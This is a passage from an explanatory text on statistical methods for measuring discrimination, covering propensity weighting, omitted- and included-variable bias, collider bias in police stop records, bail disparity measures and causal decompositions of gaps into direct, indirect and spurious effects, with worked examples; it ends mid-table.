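If the score is 0.8, the successful men have characteristics more typical of women. These men still earn high incomes, so the women's low incomes look more suspicious and the measure rises. If the score is 0, no woman has characteristics like those of the successful men, so these men drop out of the comparison and only the three men with low incomes remain.

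The example also shows that the measure can be unstable with so few people. In the middle row, five men supply 20 of the 23 units of weight, and raising their score from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the result from 0.441 to 0.509. The last row is not a usable estimate. Qureshi and colleagues warn that scores of exactly zero or one violate the method's overlap condition, which requires people from both groups at every combination of characteristics.

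Propensity scores are usually applied to a whole file, where these problems are smaller. Žliobaitė mentions a study that sorted people into five strata by their scores and measured the gap in each, which makes it possible to stratify on many variables at once. Weighting a whole file still requires choosing a reference group. Weighting Berkeley's male applicants so that their choice of department matches the women's gives an adjusted gap of −0.1 points, the same as in the decomposition with men's rates as the reference.

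### What the weights changed in real data

Qureshi and colleagues compared the plain and causal risk differences on two datasets, using 15 neighbours for each person or place. In the Adult data, they based the propensity score on marital status, age, occupation and weekly hours, and left out "relationship" because it reveals a person's sex. Among women with low incomes, the causal risk difference was mostly lower than the plain one. The plain measure had therefore overstated the discrimination by including differences that these variables could explain.

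The second dataset, Communities and Crime, describes 1,994 communities. The protected group consisted of communities with a black majority, and the unfavourable outcome was a high rate of violent crime. The plain risk difference was lower than the causal one, which shows that adjustment can widen a gap. But nobody decides to give a community a high crime rate, so it is hard to see how the adjusted gap could measure discrimination in a decision. The Adult data have the same problem to a lesser degree, because many different employers set the incomes in a census.

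Qureshi and colleagues also looked for the groups of women with the highest causal risk differences in the Adult data. The difference averaged 20.2 points for low-income women who were single, divorced, widowed or living apart from their husbands, and 27.4 points for those in this group who did clerical work. Married women had an advantage of 1.2 points. Qureshi and colleagues argue that marital status should not affect income, and that such patterns could serve in court as evidence of discrimination.

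This is hard to reconcile with another of their tests. They altered the Adult data by changing 80% of the high incomes among divorced people to low ones, in effect a severe penalty for divorce. The plain risk difference hardly moved, but the causal one fell, especially among people whose characteristics were typical of women. Qureshi and colleagues count this as a success, because marital status was in the propensity score and the method correctly attributed the change to it. But if marital status should not affect income, a divorce penalty that falls more heavily on women is not a legitimate explanation for their lower incomes. An analyst who includes marital status in the score has already decided to treat it as a legitimate explanation.

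## When the adjustment itself misleads

Controlling for a variable such as marital status can distort an adjusted gap. So can omitting a relevant variable, measuring one badly, or using data that leave out some of the people concerned. Depending on the error, the adjusted gap may exaggerate discrimination, hide it, or have the wrong sign.

### A factor missing from the file

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who consider an applicant's payment history when the data do not include it:

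- group – payment history → approval

The dash means that group and payment history are associated, for whatever reason. Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded income, 70% of the comparison group and 50% of the protected group have a clean payment history. The officer ignores group and approves 90% of applicants with a clean history and 40% of the others. As a result, the officer approves 75% of the comparison group and 65% of the protected group. An analyst who compares applicants with equal incomes will find a 10-percentage-point gap and may blame the officer for it.

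This error is called omitted-variable bias. Here it equals the difference between the groups' shares of clean histories (0.20) times the effect of a clean history on approval (0.50), which is 0.10. If the protected group had the better histories, the bias would have the opposite sign and could hide real discrimination. Jung and colleagues consider the problem typical, since hardly any file contains everything a decision-maker saw, and most of what is missing will be at least weakly related to group.

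### A factor that should have stayed out

Controlling for as much as possible creates a problem that the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. The classic illustration is the 1971 US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion, and far fewer black than white employees had one. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, regardless of the company's motive.

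Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn the case into a small model:

- race – diploma → promotion
- experience → promotion

In the model, nobody without a diploma gets promoted. For employees with a diploma, the chance of promotion rises from 0 for the least experienced to 1 for the most experienced, and averages one half. Half the employees are black, half have diplomas, and ρ is the correlation between being black and having a diploma. If ρ is −0.4, 30% of black and 70% of white employees have a diploma, so the company promotes 15% of black and 35% of white employees.

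An analyst who compares employees with the same experience and diploma status finds a gap of zero. If the analyst matches on experience alone, the gap is ρ/2, or 20 points to the disadvantage of black employees. The zero correctly shows that the company treats black and white diploma-holders alike. But the dispute was about the diploma requirement, and controlling for the diploma assumes that the requirement is legitimate.

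Included-variable bias can also conceal intent, as when an analyst looking for deliberate redlining controls for neighbourhood.

It is often unclear which variables to leave out. Zip code may stand in for race, but it may also contain information that a lender can legitimately use, so including it risks included-variable bias and excluding it risks omitted-variable bias. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their weight in the regression. Jung and colleagues object that any particular cap is hard to defend. Even the diploma may have predicted job performance slightly, in which case neither including nor excluding it is quite right.

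### Controlling only for risk

Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, gives each variable as much weight as it deserves for predicting what the decision-maker is supposed to care about. They tried it on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk someone they had stopped, meaning pat down the outer clothing, if they believed the person was carrying a weapon. The purpose of a frisk is therefore fairly clear, and the records show whether officers found a weapon. The method has three steps:

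1. Take the people whom officers frisked in 2008 and 2009, and train a model to predict who had a weapon from everything recorded before the frisk, including race.
2. Use the model to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, then fit a logistic regression of the decision to frisk on race and estimated risk.
3. Check how much the result could change if officers had seen something relevant that the records lack.

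The equation in the second step is:

P(frisk) = logit⁻¹[ θ + g(risk) ]

Here θ is zero for white people and takes another value for the minority group, g is a curve the analyst chooses, and logit⁻¹ turns log-odds into a probability. The odds ratio between minority and white people with the same risk is e^θ.

The first step includes race because leaving out a protected characteristic can make the risk estimates wrong. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that leaves out sex overestimates women's risk.

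Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. These are the odds ratios relative to white people:

| Controls | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

These numbers, like the heart study's, are easy to misread. Officers frisked black people 1.3 times as often as white people, not 1.7 times.

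Controlling for everything removes most of the gap because the records include items such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some racial groups but which are weak evidence that someone has a weapon. Adjusting for these items counts them as valid reasons for a frisk. Jung and colleagues had already removed hair and eye colour as obvious stand-ins for race, so the bias arises even without them.

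Controlling for risk widens the gap instead. The model estimated that 2.7% of the white people stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. If officers had based frisks on risk, they would have frisked white people more often.

To test the method, Jung and colleagues simulated 10 million stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not directly on race. Among people of equal risk, the true odds ratios were 1.6 for black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. Risk-adjusted regression recovered them almost exactly from a sample of 100,000, while the regression with all the controls showed similar frisk rates across the groups. That regression correctly showed that the simulated officers did not react to race itself, but it did not show that they were reacting to circumstances that had little to do with weapons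 and that burdened minorities more.

The third step addresses omitted variables. When the researchers deleted 20 items about the circumstances of each stop from the simulated records, the estimates barely changed. A missing factor would change them much only if it were common and related to race, weapons and the decision to frisk. In the real data, the gaps persisted even allowing for an unrecorded factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. This is fairly strong evidence that the frisks placed a burden on minorities that the risk of weapons didn't justify.

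The result depends on weapons being the only legitimate reason for a frisk. Someone might argue that a weapon near a school matters more than one elsewhere, or that frisks deter crime in some neighbourhoods. The analyst can control for these factors, as in the last row of the table, but this may reintroduce some included-variable bias.

A single odds ratio also averages over different levels of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but the reverse was true for high-risk people. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how much weight each level of risk gets.

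The method also takes risk as given, so it does not count any earlier discrimination that raised some people's risk, such as their risk of defaulting on a loan.

*Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) applies the approach to about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers searched black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with a similar estimated risk of carrying contraband. The paper also simulates a policy of searching everyone above a certain level of risk. Some versions of this policy would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps, which makes it harder to defend the existing gaps as necessary for effective policing.

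### Mediators treated as confounders

Controlling for a confounder removes a spurious part of the gap, but controlling for a mediator removes an effect of group membership. In data on sex and income, two likely mediators are:

- sex → occupation → income
- sex → hours worked → income

Suppose an employer places 80% of women and 20% of men in clerical jobs, without regard to their qualifications. Regardless of sex, 10% of clerical workers and 50% of other staff earn high incomes. Then 18% of women and 42% of men earn high incomes, a gap of 24 points. Within each type of job the gap is zero, so an analyst who adjusts for occupation would clear an employer who steered women into badly paid work.

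The propensity study of the Adult data by Qureshi and colleagues has this problem because it treats occupation and weekly hours as confounders. They include variables that correlate strongly with both sex and income, but mediators can meet that criterion too. They explain that women often work fewer hours than men and that fewer hours mean lower salaries. If women work fewer hours because of, for instance, the childcare expected of them, then the lower salaries that result are an indirect effect of sex.

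When they repeated their divorce test with clerical workers, the causal risk difference fell again, because the weights treated occupation as an explanation for women's lower incomes. It would have fallen the same way if employers had cut clerical pay because most clerical workers were women. In a third version of the test, for people with bachelor's degrees, the gap between the plain and causal risk differences stayed about the same, since education was not in the propensity score.

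Adjusting for occupation is reasonable if the question is only whether employers pay women less than men for the same work, but it can still introduce an error. Women may need exceptional ability to enter a well-paid occupation when men do not. If the data do not record ability, equal pay within that occupation would hide that the women earn less than equally able men.

### Records that contain only the people stopped

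The same error can arise without any adjustment if the selection happened before anyone compiled the file. Police records are an important example, because they normally contain only people whom officers decided to stop:

- race → stop ← behaviour → frisk
- race → frisk

Race and behaviour both affect whether officers stop someone, which makes the stop a "collider", a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Even if race and behaviour are unrelated among pedestrians, they become related among those whom officers stop. If officers stop black people for minor reasons and white people only for serious ones, the white people in the records will have behaved more suspiciously on average than the black people.

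Suppose officers observe 500 black and 500 white pedestrians. In each group, 100 people behave in a seriously suspicious way and 400 in a slightly suspicious way:

| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously suspicious: stopped | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Seriously suspicious: frisked after a stop | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) |
| Slightly suspicious: stopped | 400 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
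| Slightly suspicious: frisked after a stop | 60 (15%) | 10 (10%) |
| All people stopped: frisked | 120 of 500 (24%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All people observed: frisked | 120 of 500 (24%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

These officers stop black pedestrians more often and, among people stopped for the same behaviour, frisk black people more often. Yet the records show a lower frisk rate for black people, 24% against 30%, because so many of the black people they stopped had done little to attract attention.

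The political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo criticised studies of police violence that compare how officers treat the people they have stopped. They argued that if officers discriminate when choosing whom to stop, these comparisons can hide or understate discrimination. Johann Gaebler, who also worked on the later version of risk-adjusted regression, replied with colleagues that records of stops can be enough to answer the narrower question of whether race affects what officers do after a stop. This requires stopped people of different races to be comparable once the analyst has adjusted for what the records contain.

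In the example, if the records describe each person's behaviour accurately, comparing stopped pedestrians who behaved similarly shows that officers frisked black pedestrians more often, by 10 percentage points for serious behaviour and 5 for minor behaviour. If the records are inaccurate, even this comparison fails. Even accurate records cannot show that black pedestrians were twice as likely to be frisked overall, because they omit the 300 white pedestrians whom officers ignored.

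The New York result has the same limit. Its odds ratio of 2 compares only people whom officers had already stopped, so it leaves out any discrimination in the stops themselves. A smaller share of the black and Hispanic people stopped had weapons, which suggests that officers stopped them on weaker evidence. The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, uses this reasoning. It compares how well decisions turn out for each group, rather than how often each group receives them.

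Outcome tests can mislead too. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank applies the same threshold to everyone, but its black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, 99% against 95%, so an outcome test would wrongly suggest that it demanded more of them. This problem is called inframarginality. The test should compare people at the margin of approval, but an average repayment rate also includes borrowers well above it.

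### Bail and the risk of people never released

Judges who decide on bail are supposed to consider whether a defendant would break the conditions of release, for example by missing a court date. That is the relevant "qualification", but the file measures it badly. It shows misconduct only for defendants who went free, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done:

- race – misconduct risk → release
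- misconduct risk → recorded misconduct ← release

The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull proposed a way round this. As Grossman and colleagues set it out, their measure compares release rates among people who would behave in the same way if released:

Δ = (T_w − T_b)(1 − μ) + (F_w − F_b)μ

For white (w) or black (b) defendants, T is the share released among those who would comply with the release conditions, and F is the share released among those who would not. μ is the share of all defendants who would break the conditions if all were released.

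Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would comply: released | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Would not comply: released | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All: released | 82 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

The plain gap in release rates is 14 points. Since 50 of the 200 defendants would not comply, μ is 0.25 and Δ is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.10. On this measure, 10 of the 14 points (71%) are a disparity between people with the same potential for misconduct. The other 4 points come from the groups' different shares of people who would not comply.

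Court records would show that judges released 82 white defendants, 10 of whom then broke the conditions, and 68 black defendants, 12 of whom did. The records would lack only the shares who would break the conditions if everyone were released, which are 20% for white defendants and 30% for black defendants. With those shares, the rest of the table can be filled in by subtraction. For example, if 30 of the 100 black defendants would break the conditions and 12 of those 30 were released, the other 18 are in jail.

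Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated the missing shares by comparing judges. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The more lenient the judge, the closer the misconduct rate among those released comes to the rate for all defendants. The analyst can extend this trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This method does not require knowing what the judges saw in court, so the omitted variables that can bias an ordinary regression matter much less.

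The estimate depends on the extrapolation. If the analyst put the share of black defendants who would not comply at 40% instead of 30%, Δ in the example would fall from 10 points to 3.7. The estimate would also be wrong if officials recorded violations by black defendants more readily than the same violations by white defendants.

Grossman and colleagues reject the measure for a different reason. Judges can know at most a defendant's risk of misconduct, not what the defendant will do, so the measure suffers from inframarginality. Suppose a judge releases everyone with a 10% risk and detains everyone with a 50% risk, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 black defendants are low-risk, the unadjusted gap in release rates is 30 points. Among defendants who would comply, the judge releases 72 of 82 white defendants and 45 of 70 black defendants. Among those who would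 not, the judge releases 8 of 18 and 5 of 30. Δ is therefore 24.5 points, although the judge treated defendants with the same risk alike. Risk-adjusted regression would give a gap of zero.

The objection is persuasive if the aim is to decide whether this judge acted unjustifiably, because the judge could reduce Δ only by releasing some high-risk defendants or detaining some low-risk ones. But Δ describes a real burden: among defendants who would have complied, 36% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants are in jail, and those in jail may well feel that the court has punished them for what people who resemble them do. Δ is better suited to showing how unequally the burden of uncertain predictions falls than to proving that a judge discriminated.

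### How large the errors can get

Binkytė and colleagues derived formulas for four of these errors. The simplest versions assume straight-line relationships and measure every variable in standard deviations. In their example, an employer is suspected of discriminating against liberals. Suppose that being one standard deviation more liberal directly lowers an applicant's hiring score by 0.10 standard deviations. An analyst wants to find this true effect, α = −0.10.

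Wealth is a confounder. It makes people less liberal (β = −0.5) and, because richer applicants can afford better training, raises their hiring score (γ = 0.4). An analyst who ignores wealth makes an error of βγ = −0.20.

**Measurement.** The file lacks wealth but contains a stand-in for it, such as the value of the applicant's home, which has a correlation of λ = 0.8 with wealth. Adjusting for the stand-in leaves an error of:

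βγ(1 − λ²) / (1 − λ²β²) = −0.09

The error would be zero with a perfect stand-in (λ = 1) and the full −0.20 with a useless one (λ = 0).

**Selection.** Now leave wealth aside, and suppose that the analyst adjusts for membership of a labour union. Liberals are more likely to join (η = 0.5), and the hiring score affects membership by ε. The formula, slightly rearranged, is:

−ε(1 − α²)(η + αε) / [1 − (η + αε)²]

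The error is −0.28 if people with higher scores are more likely to join (ε = 0.5) and 0.39 if they are less likely to join (ε = −0.5).

| Analysis | Error | Estimated effect (true effect −0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores wealth | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Adjusts for home value instead of wealth | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Adjusts for union membership, ε = 0.5 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| Adjusts for union membership, ε = −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

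Ignoring wealth triples the apparent discrimination. Adjusting for home value removes a little over half of that error, so an imperfect control can help a lot and still leave the estimate almost twice as large as it should be. In the last row, an unnecessary adjustment makes it look as if the employer favoured liberals. The selection formula applies when the analyst has data on both members and non-members. Police records contain only the people stopped, so the numbers for them would differ, but the mechanism is the same.

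**Interaction.** The true effect may be an average over groups that are affected differently, as with the employer who discriminated against liberal women. If being liberal doesn't change men's scores and women are 20% of applicants, an average effect of −0.10 means an effect of −0.50 for women.

Binkytė and colleagues also estimated the errors in well-known datasets. Single confounders usually made little difference, but in the Dutch census data their combined effect was large enough to cancel out the gap. In the Communities and Crime data, adjusting for a collider such as poverty or unemployment could reverse the gap's direction. These results depend on the accuracy of the causal diagrams, many of which came from algorithms that infer the arrows from the data. One diagram, for a dataset of American criminal defendants, shows age and sex as possible confounders of race and reoffending, although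 neither can influence a person's race.

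## Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects

Adjusting a gap produces a single number that does not show what the adjustment removed. Another approach splits the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts that add up to the total. The analyst still has to decide which variables are confounders and which are mediators, but readers can see how much of the gap each kind of path accounts for.

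### The standard fairness model

Zhang and Bareinboim, and later Plečko and Bareinboim, sort the variables in a file into four sets:

- X is group membership, with x1 for the protected group and x0 for the comparison group.
- Z contains the confounders, such as age, which group membership does not influence.
- W contains the mediators, such as qualifications, which group membership may influence.
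- Y is the outcome.

In their diagram, the standard fairness model, these sets have the following connections:

- X → Y
- X → W → Y
- X ↔ Z → Y
- Z → W

The two-headed arrow means that X and Z are associated but X does not cause Z. In the hiring file, family migration history links ethnicity and age in this way.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the model to COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. It classified non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Here X is race, Z contains age and sex, and W contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. The analyst doesn't have to know how the variables within a set affect one another, for example whether prior offences led to a more serious charge, so the model is easier to draw than a full causal diagram. The model still assumes that there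 are no hidden common causes between the sets, except between X and Z. In a hiring case, an unrecorded trait that affected both an applicant's qualifications and the employer's decision would violate this assumption.

### Three counterfactual effects

Y is 1 for a favourable outcome and 0 for an unfavourable one, so the average E[Y | x1] is the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes. Y(x0) is the outcome a person would have if an intervention placed them in the comparison group, and W(x0) denotes the values their mediators would then take. Y(x1, W(x0)) is the outcome they would have if the employer treated them as a member of the protected group, but they had the qualifications they would have acquired in the comparison group.

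The counterfactual direct effect is the change in people's chances if only the treatment of their group changed and their mediators stayed the same:

DE(x0→x1 | x) = E[Y(x1, W(x0)) | x] − E[Y(x0) | x]

The counterfactual indirect effect is the change if people had the mediators they would have had in the other group, while the employer went on treating them as before:

IE(x0→x1 | x) = E[Y(x0, W(x1)) | x] − E[Y(x0) | x]

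The counterfactual spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone belonged to the comparison group. Minority applicants would still be younger on average, for instance:

SE(x0→x1) = E[Y(x0) | x1] − E[Y | x0]

The x after the bar specifies which group's chances the effect describes, because the same change may affect one group more than the other. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that each effect (direct, indirect or spurious) is zero if the diagram has no path of that kind, so a non-zero effect is evidence that such a path exists.

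### The causal explanation formula

The causal explanation formula shows how these effects make up the gap. Its derivation starts with the plain gap, or total variation:

TV = E[Y | x1] − E[Y | x0]

Two imagined rates for the protected group's members go between the two real ones. The rate E[Y(x0) | x1] is what they would have had as members of the comparison group. The rate E[Y(x0, W(x1)) | x1] is what they would have had with their own mediators but the comparison group's treatment. The gap then consists of three steps:

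- spurious: E[Y(x0) | x1] − E[Y | x0]
- indirect: E[Y(x0, W(x1)) | x1] − E[Y(x0) | x1]
- direct: E[Y | x1] − E[Y(x0, W(x1)) | x1]

Adding the steps cancels both imagined rates and leaves TV. The spurious and indirect steps match the definitions above. The direct step is a direct effect with its sign reversed, since DE(x1→x0 | x1) describes what would happen if the employer started treating protected applicants like the comparison group. (Placing people in the group they already belong to changes nothing, so Y(x1) is simply Y for them.) The formula is therefore:

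TV = SE(x0→x1) + IE(x0→x1 | x1) − DE(x1→x0 | x1)

For example, suppose the employer in the hiring file hires 30% of younger majority applicants without a certificate. A certificate adds 30 percentage points to an applicant's chance of a job, being older adds 20, and being in the minority subtracts 10. Among majority applicants, 60% have a certificate and 60% are older, while both shares are 40% among minority applicants. Age and certificates are unrelated within each group.

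| | Hiring rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants | 60% | |
| Minority applicants, had they belonged to the majority | 56% | −4 (spurious) |
| Minority applicants with their own qualifications, treated like the majority | 50% | −6 (indirect) |
| Minority applicants | 40% | −10 (direct) |

If the minority applicants had belonged to the majority, they would have had certificates as often as the majority but would still have been younger, which lowers their selection rate by 4 points. Having certificates less often lowers it by another 6 points, and the employer's penalty lowers it by 10. The total change is −20 points, which is the file's risk difference with its sign reversed. The same four rates also split the selection ratio of 0.67 into three factors, 0.93 × 0.89 × 0.80, apart from rounding.

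In the earlier example of two departments whose opposing gaps cancelled, men are the comparison group and department is the mediator. There are no confounders, so the spurious effect is zero. The women's choice of departments produces an indirect effect of +0.15 and the departments' treatment of women produces a direct effect of −0.15, which add up to the overall gap of zero.

### Estimating the parts from data

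The formula is arithmetic and holds for any decision rule. Estimating the two imagined rates requires assumptions, because they are not in the data. Under the standard fairness model, an analyst can use majority applicants of a given age to estimate how minority applicants of that age would have fared in the majority. The analyst takes the majority's hiring rate at each age and averages these rates over the minority's ages. For the rate with the minority's own qualifications, the analyst takes the majority's hiring rate at each combination of age and qualification and averages over the minority's combinations.

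In symbols, with sums over all values of z and w:

- spurious = Σ E[Y | x0, z, w] × P(w | x0, z) × [P(z | x1) − P(z | x0)]
- indirect = Σ E[Y | x0, z, w] × [P(w | x1, z) − P(w | x0, z)] × P(z | x1)
- direct = Σ {E[Y | x1, z, w] − E[Y | x0, z, w]} × P(w | x1, z) × P(z | x1)

Each line switches one input from the comparison group's to the protected group's, first the mix of confounders, then the mediators, then the treatment. The right-hand side contains only observable rates and shares. Like propensity weighting, the calculation needs overlap between the groups or a statistical model to estimate the missing rates.

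If all relationships are linear and have no interactions, ordinary regressions are enough to estimate the three effects. The direct effect is the group coefficient in a regression of the outcome on group, confounders and mediators. The indirect effect is the effect of group on the mediator times the effect of the mediator on the outcome, which is −0.20 × 0.30 = −0.06 in the hiring example. The spurious effect is the groups' difference in the confounder times the confounder's total effect on the outcome, including its effect through the mediator, which is −0.20 × 0.20 = −0.04 in the same example.

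Zhang and Bareinboim also calculated the parts for an invented nonlinear model. The outcome occurs if a weighted sum of group, confounder, mediator and random noise from a logistic distribution crosses a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the gap is 0.352, of which 0.231 is spurious, 0.046 indirect and 0.075 direct. (The paper prints the spurious and indirect values in swapped order, but its later results fit only this assignment.)

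They then used the split to compare three policies, each of which closes one kind of path:

| Path closed | Predicted gap |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.277 |
| Indirect | 0.306 |
| Spurious | 0.121 |

Closing the spurious path reduces the gap the most at every threshold tested. These predictions subtract one effect from the gap and leave the other two unchanged. This is exact for the direct path if the decision-maker starts treating everyone like the comparison group. It may not be exact for the indirect path, because in a nonlinear model changing the mediators can also change the direct and spurious effects.

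Another proposed use concerns affirmative action, which American courts require to be "narrowly tailored". If the employer in the hiring example drops the 10-point penalty, a 10-point gap remains because of differences in age and qualifications. Zhang and Bareinboim call a preference for minority applicants narrowly tailored if it is no larger than the remaining gap. Here, a preference of more than 10 points would open a gap in the other direction. This limits the preference, but it doesn't show that the employer ought to make up for differences in age or qualifications at all.

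### Why the parts depend on the starting point

The formula has a second version, which starts with the comparison group's members and changes their treatment first, then their mediators and finally their confounders:

TV = DE(x0→x1 | x0) − IE(x1→x0 | x0) − SE(x1→x0)

Both versions add up to the same gap. In the hiring and departments examples, they also split it into the same parts, because the penalty for belonging to the protected group is the same for everyone.

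In real data, the two versions can give different direct effects. If department is the only mediator and there are no confounders, they match the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder results for Berkeley's six largest departments, the first with men's rates as the reference and the second with women's. The direct effect favours women by 0.1 points in the first version and 7.1 in the second. The second is larger because women's lead in admission rates was largest in department A, where far more men than women applied.

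The first version is closer to what a complaint of discrimination alleges, since it is based on how women would have fared in their chosen departments if the departments had treated them like men.

A third option, used by Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, is to average over the whole population instead of one group's members. They define the spurious effect as the part of the gap that the total causal effect doesn't explain. They also split the indirect effect among several mediators by switching them one at a time. The order of switching can change each mediator's share, but they prove that it doesn't if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other among people in the same group with the same confounder values. They could not establish a similar result for splitting the spurious effect among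 confounders.

### Causal fairness analysis

Plečko and Bareinboim developed these ideas into a general framework, causal fairness analysis, which links measures of disparity to the mechanisms that produce it. The framework covers detecting bias in past decisions, constructing fair predictions and designing fair decision policies. Analysts can apply it to their own data using a step-by-step procedure, the "Fairness Cookbook", and an R package.

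They illustrate the basic problem with a simplified model of Berkeley. Half of the women apply to science departments, and the men's share is larger by λ. A woman applying to an arts or humanities department has a 10% chance of admission. Applying to a science department adds β to an applicant's chance, and being a man adds α. Men's admission rate then exceeds women's by:

α + λβ

The direct part of the gap is α and the indirect part is λβ. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the university does not discriminate directly, and the gap is 0.14, as in the real data. If instead α = 0.14 and λ = 0, the gap is the same but comes entirely from direct discrimination.

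Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training an algorithm until the plain gap is zero almost never guarantees acceptable values for the causal measures. The cancelling departments show how this can happen, since an algorithm could have a gap of zero because a direct effect offsets an indirect one.

### Gender and income in census data

Berarducci and colleagues built software, FairMind, that automates much of this analysis. The user names the outcome, the protected characteristic, the confounders and the mediators. The program calculates the effects and passes the figures to a language model, which writes a report. When the language model instead worked directly from the raw records of 395 students, it got the total effect wrong.

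A test of FairMind used a revised version of the Adult census data, with low income (up to $50,000) as the unfavourable outcome. The first analysis treated education as a confounder and weekly working hours as a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points.

A second analysis of the same data reached nearly the opposite result. It used native country and "relationship" (the person's role in the household) as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. Of the 17.4-point gap, 16.8 points were spurious and 1.0 indirect, while the direct effect was 0.5 points in women's favour. Berarducci and colleagues conclude that the disparity is mainly an artefact of confounding by relationship and that there is no substantial discrimination.

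This conclusion is unreliable. "Relationship" largely duplicates sex, so treating it as a confounder moves the effect of sex into the spurious part. Hardly any women are recorded as husbands, which leaves few real people for comparing the sexes within that category. FairMind avoids empty categories by adding one artificial case to each count, and these cases may determine much of the estimate. They may also explain why the plain gap fell from 19 to 17 points, although that gap should not depend on the choice of confounders and mediators. The first analysis is more plausible but has a similar weakness, because sex may influence education, which would make education a mediator rather than a confounder.

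Berarducci and colleagues compared two protected racial groups with three others, and positive and negative effects again cancelled in the average. Across the six comparisons, the total effect on income ranged from −12.6 to 9.5 points and averaged 0.6.

### ADHD and school outcomes

*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (Ai, 2026) applies the framework to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, using a national survey that followed about 23,000 American students from ninth grade. The confounders included sex, race, family background, and ninth-grade attitudes to science and expectations about education. The mediators were eleventh-grade mathematics courses and science club membership.

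The outcomes were average grades in science and mathematics subjects and "science identity", a measure of how far students see themselves as science people. Both are in standard deviations:

| | Gap | Spurious | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | −0.670 | −0.144 | −0.102 | −0.424 |
| Science identity | −0.068 | −0.040 | −0.021 | −0.007 |

There are too many variables to sum over every combination, so Ai used machine learning to predict both the outcome and who has a diagnosis. A correction keeps the estimates accurate if either model is right. All three parts of the gap in grades were statistically significant, but none of the parts of the gap in science identity were, so the data provide little evidence that ADHD affects science identity.

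A separate method estimated the total causal effect on grades at −0.530, close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, −0.526. The effect was larger for students from the richest fifth of families (−0.540) than for those from the poorest (−0.405).

The direct effect of −0.424 includes the difficulty of concentrating in class, which is part of ADHD, as well as any prejudice among teachers, so it is not a measure of discrimination by schools. The spurious part is also uncertain, because ADHD may have shaped students' expectations well before ninth grade. To the extent that it did, the expectations are mediators, and part of the "spurious" gap is an effect of ADHD.

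### Comparing a generative model with the world

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the decomposition to generative models, such as a language model that writes stories about people or invents records for testing software. These models can make up people's ages, education and incomes as well as the outcome, whereas an algorithm that predicts who will repay a loan takes applicants' ages and incomes from the data and supplies only the prediction.

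In the standard fairness model, three mechanisms produce the data. One generates group and confounders, another generates the mediators from them, and the last generates the outcome from everything else. A generative model can replace all three. Plečko measures the effect of each replacement by comparing four datasets:

1. real survey records
2. the same records, but with outcomes from the language model
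3. records with real groups and confounders, but with mediators and outcomes from the language model
4. records that come entirely from the language model

For any such mixture, an average outcome is:

Σ E_c[Y | x, z, w] × P_b(w | x′, z) × P_a(z | x″)

The letters a, b and c each stand for the real world or the model. The values x, x′ and x″ set the group separately for the direct, indirect and spurious paths, as in the ordinary formula. The analyst calculates the three effects in each dataset and subtracts each dataset's values from those of the next. This splits the difference between the model's gap and the world's gap into nine changes, one for each combination of path and mechanism. For an ordinary prediction algorithm, only the three changes from replacing the outcome mechanism can be nonzero.

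For the third dataset, for example, a language model is prompted to write a short story about a white woman aged 30 to 34 that mentions her education, income and marijuana use. Another language model then reads the story and records these details. A human reader checked 140 items and, where the story was clear enough to judge, agreed with 96.4% of what the model recorded.

Plečko tested ten open-weight models on three American surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people from each. The real effects, in percentage points, were as follows. Positive numbers mean that the outcome was more common in the protected group:

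| Outcome | Protected group | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | Black and Hispanic people | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
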